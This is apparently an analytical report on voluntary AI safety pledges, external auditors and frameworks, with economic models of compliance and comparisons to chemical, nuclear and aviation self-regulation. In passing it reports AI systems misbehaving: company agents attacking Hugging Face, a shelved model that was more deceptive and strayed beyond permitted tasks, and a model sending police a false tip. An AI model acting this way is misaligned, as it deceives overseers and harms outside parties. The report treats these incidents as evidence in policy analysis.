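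The right to publish was still worth having. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Under the Accord alone, an auditor who reached the same conclusion would report it to a committee of Anthropic's board, and the public might never learn of the disagreement.

Delaying a finding does the most damage before a launch, because a finding published after release can no longer change the decision to launch. OpenAI can request a delay but not impose one, though an assessor who wants to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because they work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their report cannot ask them to leave.

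Politics could narrow the choice of auditors too. Trump administration officials previously distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, treats the Accord as a change of attitude. If the distrust returns, a company could please Washington by picking an auditor with less experience of frontier models. In September, California passed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, so companies may have to meet an outside definition of independence anyway.

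Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged for outside evaluators before the December deadline, so the deadline mainly tests whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will do the same. Any of those four could meet it by hiring a firm that never publishes its findings.

### How the 2023 promises fared

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept the first pledge. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its AI systems. They looked for answers about each of the 16 signatories in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

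The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year later than the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

| Promise | Average score or share of companies | Why the number needs care |
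| --- | --- | --- |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Companies have every reason to advertise such schemes, so silence probably means they had none |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Some silence about security is sensible |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies | Only the agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US institute counted |
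| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies | Such reports also help to sell the product |

The study measures what companies disclosed, as the researchers acknowledge. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on securing their model weights, but a company would get that score even if it protected its weights well and published nothing about it. A company could also score well by publishing an impressive policy that it ignored. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

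Secrecy cannot explain all of the low score on weights. Each of the three requirements (protecting weights against hackers, limiting which staff can reach them, and watching for insiders who might steal them) was publicly met by at least one company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and that disclosure gave a thief no help. Other companies could probably disclose as much.

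The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their documents, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already fit the commitments. Companies whose business was frontier models also had an advantage. Measuring the pledge's effect would require a record of what each company did before July 2023, which no signatory had to provide.

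In an earlier check for *MIT Technology Review*, one year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven companies about their progress, and six replied. Her conclusions were similar. She found progress on attacking models to find flaws, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and getting outsiders to report flaws. Both checks found little evidence that companies encouraged such outside reports. Her findings are again evidence of what companies say, since they rely on the companies' own accounts.

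OpenAI's later record shows that a company can score well on disclosure and still act unsafely. OpenAI had the highest score in the study, 83%, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Months earlier, the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, according to a New York Times story summarised by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The score was not wrong, since it covered documents from 2023 and 2024, but a board, investor or minister who took it as a measure of how safely OpenAI worked would have been badly misled.

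### The frameworks that followed Seoul

Companies that signed the Seoul text pledged to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, so part of the pledge was easy to check. Twelve companies published frameworks, fewer than the 16 that originally signed. xAI met the deadline with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Because xAI had given a timeline, everyone could see that the final version was late.

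The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not include a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which the company would pause development.

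Without such numbers, the Seoul promise to hold back an intolerably dangerous model barely constrains companies, since a company can always conclude that its latest model is tolerable. But the low scores are not direct evidence of dangerous behaviour. A careful company might manage risks better than its framework suggests, and the criteria come from industries that had decades to work out how to measure acceptable risk.

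The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts assessed eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The index includes some results from tests of how models behave, but for most of what happens inside a company it relies on published documents and answers to a questionnaire. A company that answers the questionnaire has more chances to earn credit than one that doesn't.

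An index that scored conduct would need different evidence: logs of how staff responded to alerts, test results from models the company decided not to release, and a comparison of launch dates with the dates safety work finished. Embedded assessors can see some of this material, but outside academics cannot.

### When a promise got in the way

A few individual decisions give better evidence than the scores, because keeping the promise would have cost the company something.

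Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the short report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said this first release was experimental, and it published the card on 16 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Both positions were defensible, because neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul one sets a deadline for the report or specifies whether an experimental release counts. But the public was already using the model, and a safety report is most useful to people who are deciding whether to trust a product. If experimental releases don't count, any company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental.

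Companies have also changed the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it could ensure in advance that its safety measures were adequate, and it dropped that promise, as *TIME* reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The company argued that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on. (Whether that reasoning is sound depends on what rivals do, which is a question about incentives.)

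Revising a framework does not always mean retreating from it. The companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience with them, and a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless now. Both companies also announced their changes openly. But revisions make compliance hard to measure, because a company can delete a promise it is about to break and still appear to keep every promise in its current policy. A fair assessment has to compare the company's conduct with the policy that was in force when it asked for the public's trust.

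The clearest case of a company holding back came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. No law prevented the release. OpenAI gave up a new product while competing with Anthropic and Google, the kind of restraint the Seoul text calls for.

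It is less certain how much this case proves. OpenAI applied its own standards and tests. The decision also became public in the same week as the White House meeting, as Nautilus notes, and two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Releasing another deceptive model then would have been very bad for business, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even without a pledge. The sacrifice was also fairly brief, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. An embedded assessor with the right to publish could have reported how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed and whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for releasing it anyway, but the company did not announce its agreements with the four assessors until about seven weeks later.

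## When is it in a company's interest to keep an agreement that no law enforces?

OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because releasing a deceptive model would have been bad for business. Economists have studied this kind of calculation since the 1990s, mostly in companies that promised to pollute less. Their economic models fit AI imperfectly, but they help show which promises a self-interested company would keep and which it would drop once they became expensive.

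### What a company will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a company and a regulator that bargain while a possible law hangs over them. In the simplest form of the model, the company accepts a voluntary cost V if

V ≤ pR + B

where p is the chance that the government will otherwise regulate, R is what regulation would cost the company, and B is any benefit from joining. Suppose that regulation would cost $100 million and joining brings no benefit of its own. If the chance of regulation is 30%, the company will accept a voluntary cost of up to $30 million. If the chance is 5%, it will accept only $5 million.

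Keeping an agreement can take time as well as money. If each day of delay costs Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, $2 million, a 30% threat makes it worth waiting up to 15 days, and a 5% threat up to two and a half days.

These figures are the most a company would accept. The government, in turn, won't accept a deal that gives it less than it expects to get from the legislature. Suppose safety rises with the square root of spending, because the first precautions are the most useful, so $100 million buys ten units of safety and $25 million buys five. A 30% chance of the law is then worth three units on average, which a voluntary deal could deliver for $9 million. Any deal between $9 million and $30 million leaves both sides better off. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) shows that with a single company a mutually beneficial deal always exists.

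Bargaining power determines where in that range the deal falls. Under a 30% threat, a government that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets $30 million of effort, while a company that can make one provides only $9 million. A stronger threat raises both ends of the range. At 5%, the range is $250,000 to $5 million, so a government with all the bargaining power would get less than a government with none would get at 30%.

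The cut from 90 days to 30 in Executive Order 14409 suggests that the companies had a good deal of bargaining power, although fear of losing ground to China also played a part.

The formula also helps explain why access agreements lasted while Congress was deadlocked. Their benefit to the company, B, is well above zero because government testers find faults for free. If that help is worth $10 million to a company, even a 5% threat is enough to make it worth keeping an agreement that costs $15 million.

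However, the simple formula applies only if cooperation removes the threat of regulation. A company that expects a law anyway has less reason to pay for a deal. If r is the chance of regulation when the company cooperates, the condition becomes V ≤ (p − r)R + B. If cooperation only lowers the chance from 30% to 20%, the most the company will spend on the deal falls from $30 million to $10 million. The Biden White House called the 2023 pledges a first step while officials worked on regulation. That was honest, but it gave companies little reason to think that expensive compliance would spare them a law.

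R can also be negative. OpenAI wants a single national safety regime, and a federal law that replaced several state laws might save it money. A company that wants a law won't volunteer anything to avoid it.

### Doing just enough

Companies can also lower the chance of regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a game in stages. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers who want less pollution then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, they and the companies fight over how strict the law will be.

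Suppose a strict law would give campaigners ten units of benefit, and campaigning for it would take money and effort worth four. Companies can make the campaign not worthwhile by voluntarily providing slightly more than six units. If campaigning would take ten or more, companies need not volunteer anything. If it would take almost nothing, they would have to volunteer nearly everything the law would require, and may prefer to risk a political fight over the law. Companies therefore volunteer most when their opponents are strong enough to be a threat but would still settle for what companies are willing to provide.

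Maxwell and colleagues conclude that companies and campaigners both gain when companies head off a law by cutting pollution voluntarily. In their model, voluntary cuts raise the total reduction that campaigners would win by fighting for a law, so campaigners who still choose not to fight must be doing better than they would have without the cuts. This result assumes that campaigners can see what the companies have done and that the companies can't undo it, for instance because they have built cleaner equipment into their factories. AI pledges often don't meet these conditions. An AI company can quickly rewrite its safety policy, so it could head off a law with a strong promise and weaken the promise once campaigners have stopped pushing for the law.

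Modest promises may be enough to weaken demand for strict regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

Political scientists call the background threat the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to give orders. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) found that in European environmental policy, the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them.

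A credible threat of legislation can also wreck a working agreement. European transport companies used many incompatible containers in the 1990s, and in 1997 a group of companies that combined road and rail transport reached a preliminary agreement on common designs. Meyer (2012) reports in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that in 2003 the European Commission hinted it would legislate unless the industry adopted a common standard. Companies believed the threat, and their cooperation began to fail soon afterwards. Meyer argues that this happened because the threat exposed a technical process to political conflict. Companies have good reason to fight a standard they dislike if it may become compulsory, whereas they can ignore a voluntary one.

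The Accord could have the same problem. The signatories' minimum standards for internal controls are due the day before the Super Intelligence Force makes its recommendations. If companies expect those standards to become the basis of a law, each has a reason to keep them weak or to model them on what it already does.

### Free riders and companies that join for cover

When an agreement involves several companies, each would like the others to do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical companies that each earn $100 and emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants to cut their total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax if they don't do this voluntarily. The table shows company A's profit first and company B's second.

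| | B joins | B stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both join, each cuts two units. If only A joins, it has to cut four, which leaves it with $84. That is still more than the $64 it would have after the tax, so A doesn't quit. B earns $100 without cutting anything, so it has no reason to join. The stable outcome is therefore one participant and one free rider.

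Dawson and Segerson prove the same result for larger industries. The only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members still gain from taking part, because each member knows that if it leaves, the deal will collapse and the government will impose the tax. It can also be stable for every company to stay out, if none would gain by meeting the target alone. In that case, a voluntary deal that would benefit the whole industry may never start.

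In this model the free rider does no harm to the environment, because the participant makes the cuts the free rider skips. But in AI safety, Anthropic can't make another developer's untested model safe by testing its own twice as thoroughly. Some benefits spread, since developers can learn from a jailbreak found in someone else's model, but a deal that leaves out a single reckless developer may fail to prevent the accident it was designed to prevent.

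A small industry has an advantage in sustaining voluntary agreements, because no leading company could safely free ride if the government would regulate everyone as soon as one leader refused to take part. The US government did not respond that way when Microsoft stayed out of the Accord. Microsoft has an access agreement with CAISI, so it isn't free riding on everything, but it suffered no obvious penalty for staying out.

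Membership also attracts companies that need a better reputation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, which draws on his work with Jennifer Nash and Andrew King, explains that outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation. A safety programme helps repair that reputation, and members can cite it in court as evidence that they took reasonable care. Both benefits are worth most to the worst performers. After joining, a company may even spend less on safety because membership protects it, which economists call moral hazard. Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join the American chemical industry's programme, which at first let members monitor themselves and had never expelled anyone.

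The Accord is open to the same abuse because it has no entry test and no procedure for expelling a member. There is no evidence that any of the six signatories signed to deflect criticism. But a signature alone doesn't show whether a company has worked with outside evaluators for years or intends to hire the least demanding auditor it can find.

### Why a company might keep its word

After signing an agreement, a company has to decide with each new model whether to keep it. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Suppose a company earns 3 each year if everyone keeps a safety agreement. A company that secretly cheats, perhaps by skipping a promised test to launch earlier, earns 5. If someone discovers the breach, the agreement ends permanently, and every company earns 1 a year from then on, whether a race or regulation follows.

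Whether a company benefits from keeping such an agreement depends on how much it cares about the future. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar a year from now, so a company with a δ of 0.9 values next year's dollar at 90 cents. The discount factor reflects both impatience and doubt about whether the agreement will still exist next year. Let q be the chance that someone detects a breach in the year it happens.

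1. Cheating for one year gains the company 5 − 3 = 2.
2. If someone detects it, the company loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later year. Next year's loss is worth 2δ today, the following year's is worth 2δ², and so on. The whole series adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ).
3. Detection is uncertain, so the expected loss is q × 2δ/(1 − δ).
4. The company keeps the deal if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 2. That gives qδ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

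If every breach comes to light, keeping the agreement is in a company's interest only if its discount factor is at least 0.5. If only one breach in four comes to light, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. These thresholds are the same for a company that plans to cheat every year until someone notices.

Suppose that a company discounts future money at 10% a year and sees a 20% chance each year that politics will end the deal regardless of what the company does. Its discount factor is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. It would keep the deal only if the chance of detecting a breach were at least 37.5% a year. It would therefore keep a deal under which every breach is detected, but break one under which three in four go unnoticed.

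Frequent checks make the agreement much easier to sustain. If the company can cheat for only three months before the next check, its discount factor per quarter rises to about 0.92, and a detection rate of about one in 12 each quarter is enough. This is one argument for having evaluators work inside a company all year.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) includes a general theorem that sufficiently patient parties can sustain a contract without a court if monitoring publicly reveals every violation and both sides can credibly threaten to stop cooperating. But real monitoring misses some violations and produces false accusations. False findings, private monitoring and strategic investment by the parties could make agreement harder, while repeated renewal could make it easier, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of deals to restrain AI development.

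If an honest company in the example is falsely accused with probability f each year, and the deal then collapses, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + q − 2f). False accusations raise the threshold in two ways. Honesty protects the company less, and the deal is worth less because it may collapse by mistake. With one breach in four detected and a 10% rate of false accusations, the discount factor must be at least 0.95, and at a 12.5% rate no company is patient enough to keep the agreement.

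Vague promises make it easier both to see a breach where there was none and to overlook a real one. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody could tell from the text whether it had. A rival could have called Google's conduct a breach if it wanted an excuse to drop its own promises, or ignored it if it wanted to keep the deal.

### Do the models fit frontier AI?

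Companies have more reason to keep an agreement when there are only a few leading developers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a regulator that brokers deals between developers. It argues that a small group acts as if it placed a high value on future payoffs, because the same companies are almost certain to need each other again. Its examples include the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who enforced agreements without courts by refusing to trade with anyone who cheated. It warns that the threat of exclusion is weak unless violations are visible and enough companies take part.

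AI companies can't easily copy the Maghribi traders because, as Lenox points out, American antitrust law forbids competitors to organise a boycott, and a member can escape a voluntary programme's penalties by leaving it. In the repeated game, everyone punishes a cheat by abandoning the deal, which in AI would mean that several companies lower their safeguards because one did. The public would bear much of that risk. A better penalty, such as the loss of government contracts or early warnings about threats, would fall only on the cheat.

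Being first to a major advance could be worth far more than the 5 in the example. If the payoff from cheating is 11, the discount factor must be at least 0.8 even when every breach comes to light, and about 0.94 when one in four does. If the winner would gain a lead that no rival could close, it would lose nothing when the deal collapsed, so it would gain by cheating however patient it was. No company has such a lead so far. But the decision to cheat depends on what companies expect, and one that thinks its models will soon speed up its own research has more reason to believe that a small lead will grow.

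Companies may still choose to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-maximising developers whose products become more hazardous the further they get ahead of safety research. A joint slowdown is more likely to be stable when safety research advances quickly, the hazard is high and companies care more about the future. The prospect of everyone racing later can also persuade companies to hold back now. The paper notes that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call to slow development. Their support is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would keep an agreement, since a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to slow down.

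The hazard in this model deters companies only as far as they expect a catastrophe to hurt them, but much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in them. A chief executive who thinks the danger is small will also see little reason to wait, whatever the true risk.

Breaches are especially hard to see before a model's release. Anyone can check whether a company published a report at launch, but few outsiders know what it is training or how its staff use an unreleased model. Even the companies miss things, as when Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police. Checking a promise about how a company uses models internally therefore requires someone inside with access to the records, such as METR's staff at Anthropic.

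Developers outside the deal make keeping it less profitable. Suppose that Chinese and open-model developers take customers from companies that pause for safety tests, so that a company earns 2.5 instead of 3 by keeping the deal. If it still earns 5 by cheating and 1 after the deal collapses, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 when every breach is detected, and from 0.8 to 0.87 when one in four is. Outsiders also affect the threat of regulation. A law that bound only American companies would hurt them more if foreign rivals were exempt, which raises R. But a government worried about those rivals is less likely to pass the law, which lowers p. President Trump's decision to call off the May signing suggests that the second effect has been strong in Washington.

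The repeated game partly supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its 2023 training promise, that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do gives them no reason to stop, and the company that keeps it loses business. But the game also suggests replacing it with a promise to stop if the other leading companies stop and all of them can check that the others have done so. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards also depends on what rivals do. It requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has changed and to announce the adjustment, which makes it harder to use a rival's imagined breach as an excuse. However, the clause covers only safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the condition has been met.

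### Which promises should be stable?

In these models, a promise is stable when a company gains more from keeping it, including by avoiding regulation, than it gives up, and when outsiders would soon notice a breach and could punish the company for it. Companies must also expect the agreement to continue, and it must include any rival that could take the lead by cheating. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* adds that successful programmes have a forum where members can change the rules. Without one, an AI company that has promised to run a test that is now outdated must either keep a useless promise or break it.

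Current promises differ considerably by this standard. The last column is inferred from the models, not from what companies have done.

| Promise | Cost to the company | Would outsiders notice a breach? | Expected stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire an external auditor | Low | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor | High |
| Give an agency a model before release | Some delay, partly repaid in free testing | The agency would, at launch | Fairly high |
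| Report incidents in internal tests | Lawsuits and embarrassment | Often not | Low without inside monitoring |
| Stop developing a dangerous model | Possibly the lead over rivals | Rarely | Low unless rivals verifiably stop too |

Detection achieves little if the company faces no consequences. UK AISI knew at once that it had not received Mythos 5.1, so in the terms of the game q was 1. But Britain had no penalty ready and little to withdraw except its testers' help. Even a very patient company has little reason to keep a deal if it loses almost nothing when the deal collapses.

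## What happened when other hazardous industries relied on voluntary oversight?

In the 1990s, American chemical companies operated under a voluntary agreement with almost no penalty for breaking it. Factories had to report their emissions, so economists could measure what the agreement achieved, which nobody can yet do for AI. Nuclear operators, pilots and genetic engineers worked under voluntary schemes with quite different designs, some of which had better results.

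### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Industry polls also found that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant, so Union Carbide's accident hurt careful companies too. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

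Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" in waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the association said the approach relied on persuasion, with no threat of punishment behind it.

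King and Lenox tested the programme using the reports that factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

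Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. Their results are therefore better evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm.

Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could still truthfully have pointed to great progress since the programme began.

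Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution are keener to join, and better if the keener companies already plan to cut it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, deal with this by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make joining more worthwhile for the whole company without directly changing what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If Louisiana plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere pollute more or less than similar plants, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if cleaner technology developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana, and the two economists ran statistical checks for this.

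The final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of typical reductions. Members may have relaxed because they felt protected, although emissions data cannot show managers' motives.

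The evidence suggests that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, but it might have succeeded at things that emissions don't measure, such as preparing for emergencies. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill cites an analysis that considers the programme a success and credits peer pressure among executives.

### Outside certification

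The association later added the outside checks that critics had asked for. In 2002 it announced that every member would need certification from an independent auditor, with first audits due by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Companies have to renew the certificate every three years. By 2002 government rules already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the old codes added little to what the law required.

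In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification made no detectable difference to emissions. They compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. A company passed if it had procedures for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, regardless of how much its plants emitted.

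Such certificates are sometimes useful. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 cut pollution more than others did. Those plants had sought certification voluntarily, whereas Responsible Care required it of every member, including reluctant ones.

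A company could pass its audit under the Accord while its models continue to enter other people's systems, unless the external auditors test what the company's controls prevent.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to also set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). However, INPO wrote the part of the report about itself.

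*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in 2011, when it inspected each of 66 sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined whether the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to treat safety as box-ticking.

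INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Neither the public nor most employees learned the other grades. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly to inspectors because they trust the information will stay private.

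The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear operators insure their plants against damage and interruptions through an insurer they jointly own. The insurer sees INPO's evaluations and charges less for well-rated sites. It also requires any utility that leaves INPO to show how it will get equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had left.

Besides the insurer, INPO has the backing of the NRC, which can close a plant. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. INPO can also take its complaints to a utility's board and, if that fails, suspend the utility's membership.

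Inspections like these are expensive. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, which the utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. It matched industry salaries so that it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected. CAISI receives about a tenth of that budget from the government each year.

The industry's record improved greatly. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes the change in detail and presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' position after Three Mile Island, when another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

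It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so economists cannot compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry. Federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox note that Rees himself pointed to other advantages the nuclear industry had over chemicals. It had fewer companies, regulation reduced competition between them, and the NRC served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

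### Peach Bottom

The most famous test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO's warnings prompted the NRC to shut the plant in March 1987, and its harsh criticism later led to several executives losing their jobs. The rest of the industry learned from the case that INPO had real power.

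INPO gets less credit for the shutdown in a chronology by its own president, Zack Pate. Pate set it out in a letter to the utility's board, and a senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade. It sent letters, made extra visits and inspected ahead of schedule. In late 1986 it raised the grade slightly, to a 4.

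Meanwhile, control room operators slept on shift, played video games and had rubber-band fights, according to interviews in the company's internal investigation. On one occasion everyone in the room was reportedly asleep. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. When managers did not act on their complaints, the engineers went to the NRC, which ordered the shutdown.

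INPO identified the plant's problems more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix them. The reactors stopped only after whistleblowers and a regulator with legal powers intervened. INPO had more influence afterwards, when the company needed permission to restart. It criticised the company's recovery plan for blaming the operators but not head office. Pate also asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, so that organisations with power over the company would see the confidential findings.

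In AI, an embedded assessor or an auditor under the Accord could face the same situation as INPO in 1986, when it had correctly diagnosed a problem but management disagreed. Unlike INPO, the assessor or auditor would have no equivalent of the NRC to step in.

### Aviation: confessing to someone else

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding with air traffic control. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

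In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a scheme for pilots and others to report near misses. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the sender with questions. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender, date-stamped as proof of reporting. NASA warns the FAA or airlines about urgent hazards and puts anonymous reports in a public database.

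The sender also gets limited protection from punishment. The FAA will not fine someone or suspend their licence over a violation if they reported it within ten days, broke the rule by accident, and had no other violation in the previous five years. For example, a pilot who mistakenly lands on the wrong runway without hurting anyone can get this protection by reporting it. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names attached.

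The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years, which shows that aviation workers trust it. Analysts can't tell from these figures how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. They also can't use the reports to calculate how common an error is, because people choose what to report. But a few reports about the same confusing runway sign are enough to justify moving it.

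This design would only partly solve the problem of AI incident reporting. It mainly protects individuals, so a version for AI might take reports from engineers, such as the OpenAI staff who let a test continue after an alert in June 2026. The protection also depends on formal regulation. Pilots value immunity because the FAA would otherwise punish some of them. An AI company that faces no federal penalty for an incident would gain little from immunity, although protection from lawsuits might be very valuable to it.

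### Genetic engineering: rules that came with the money

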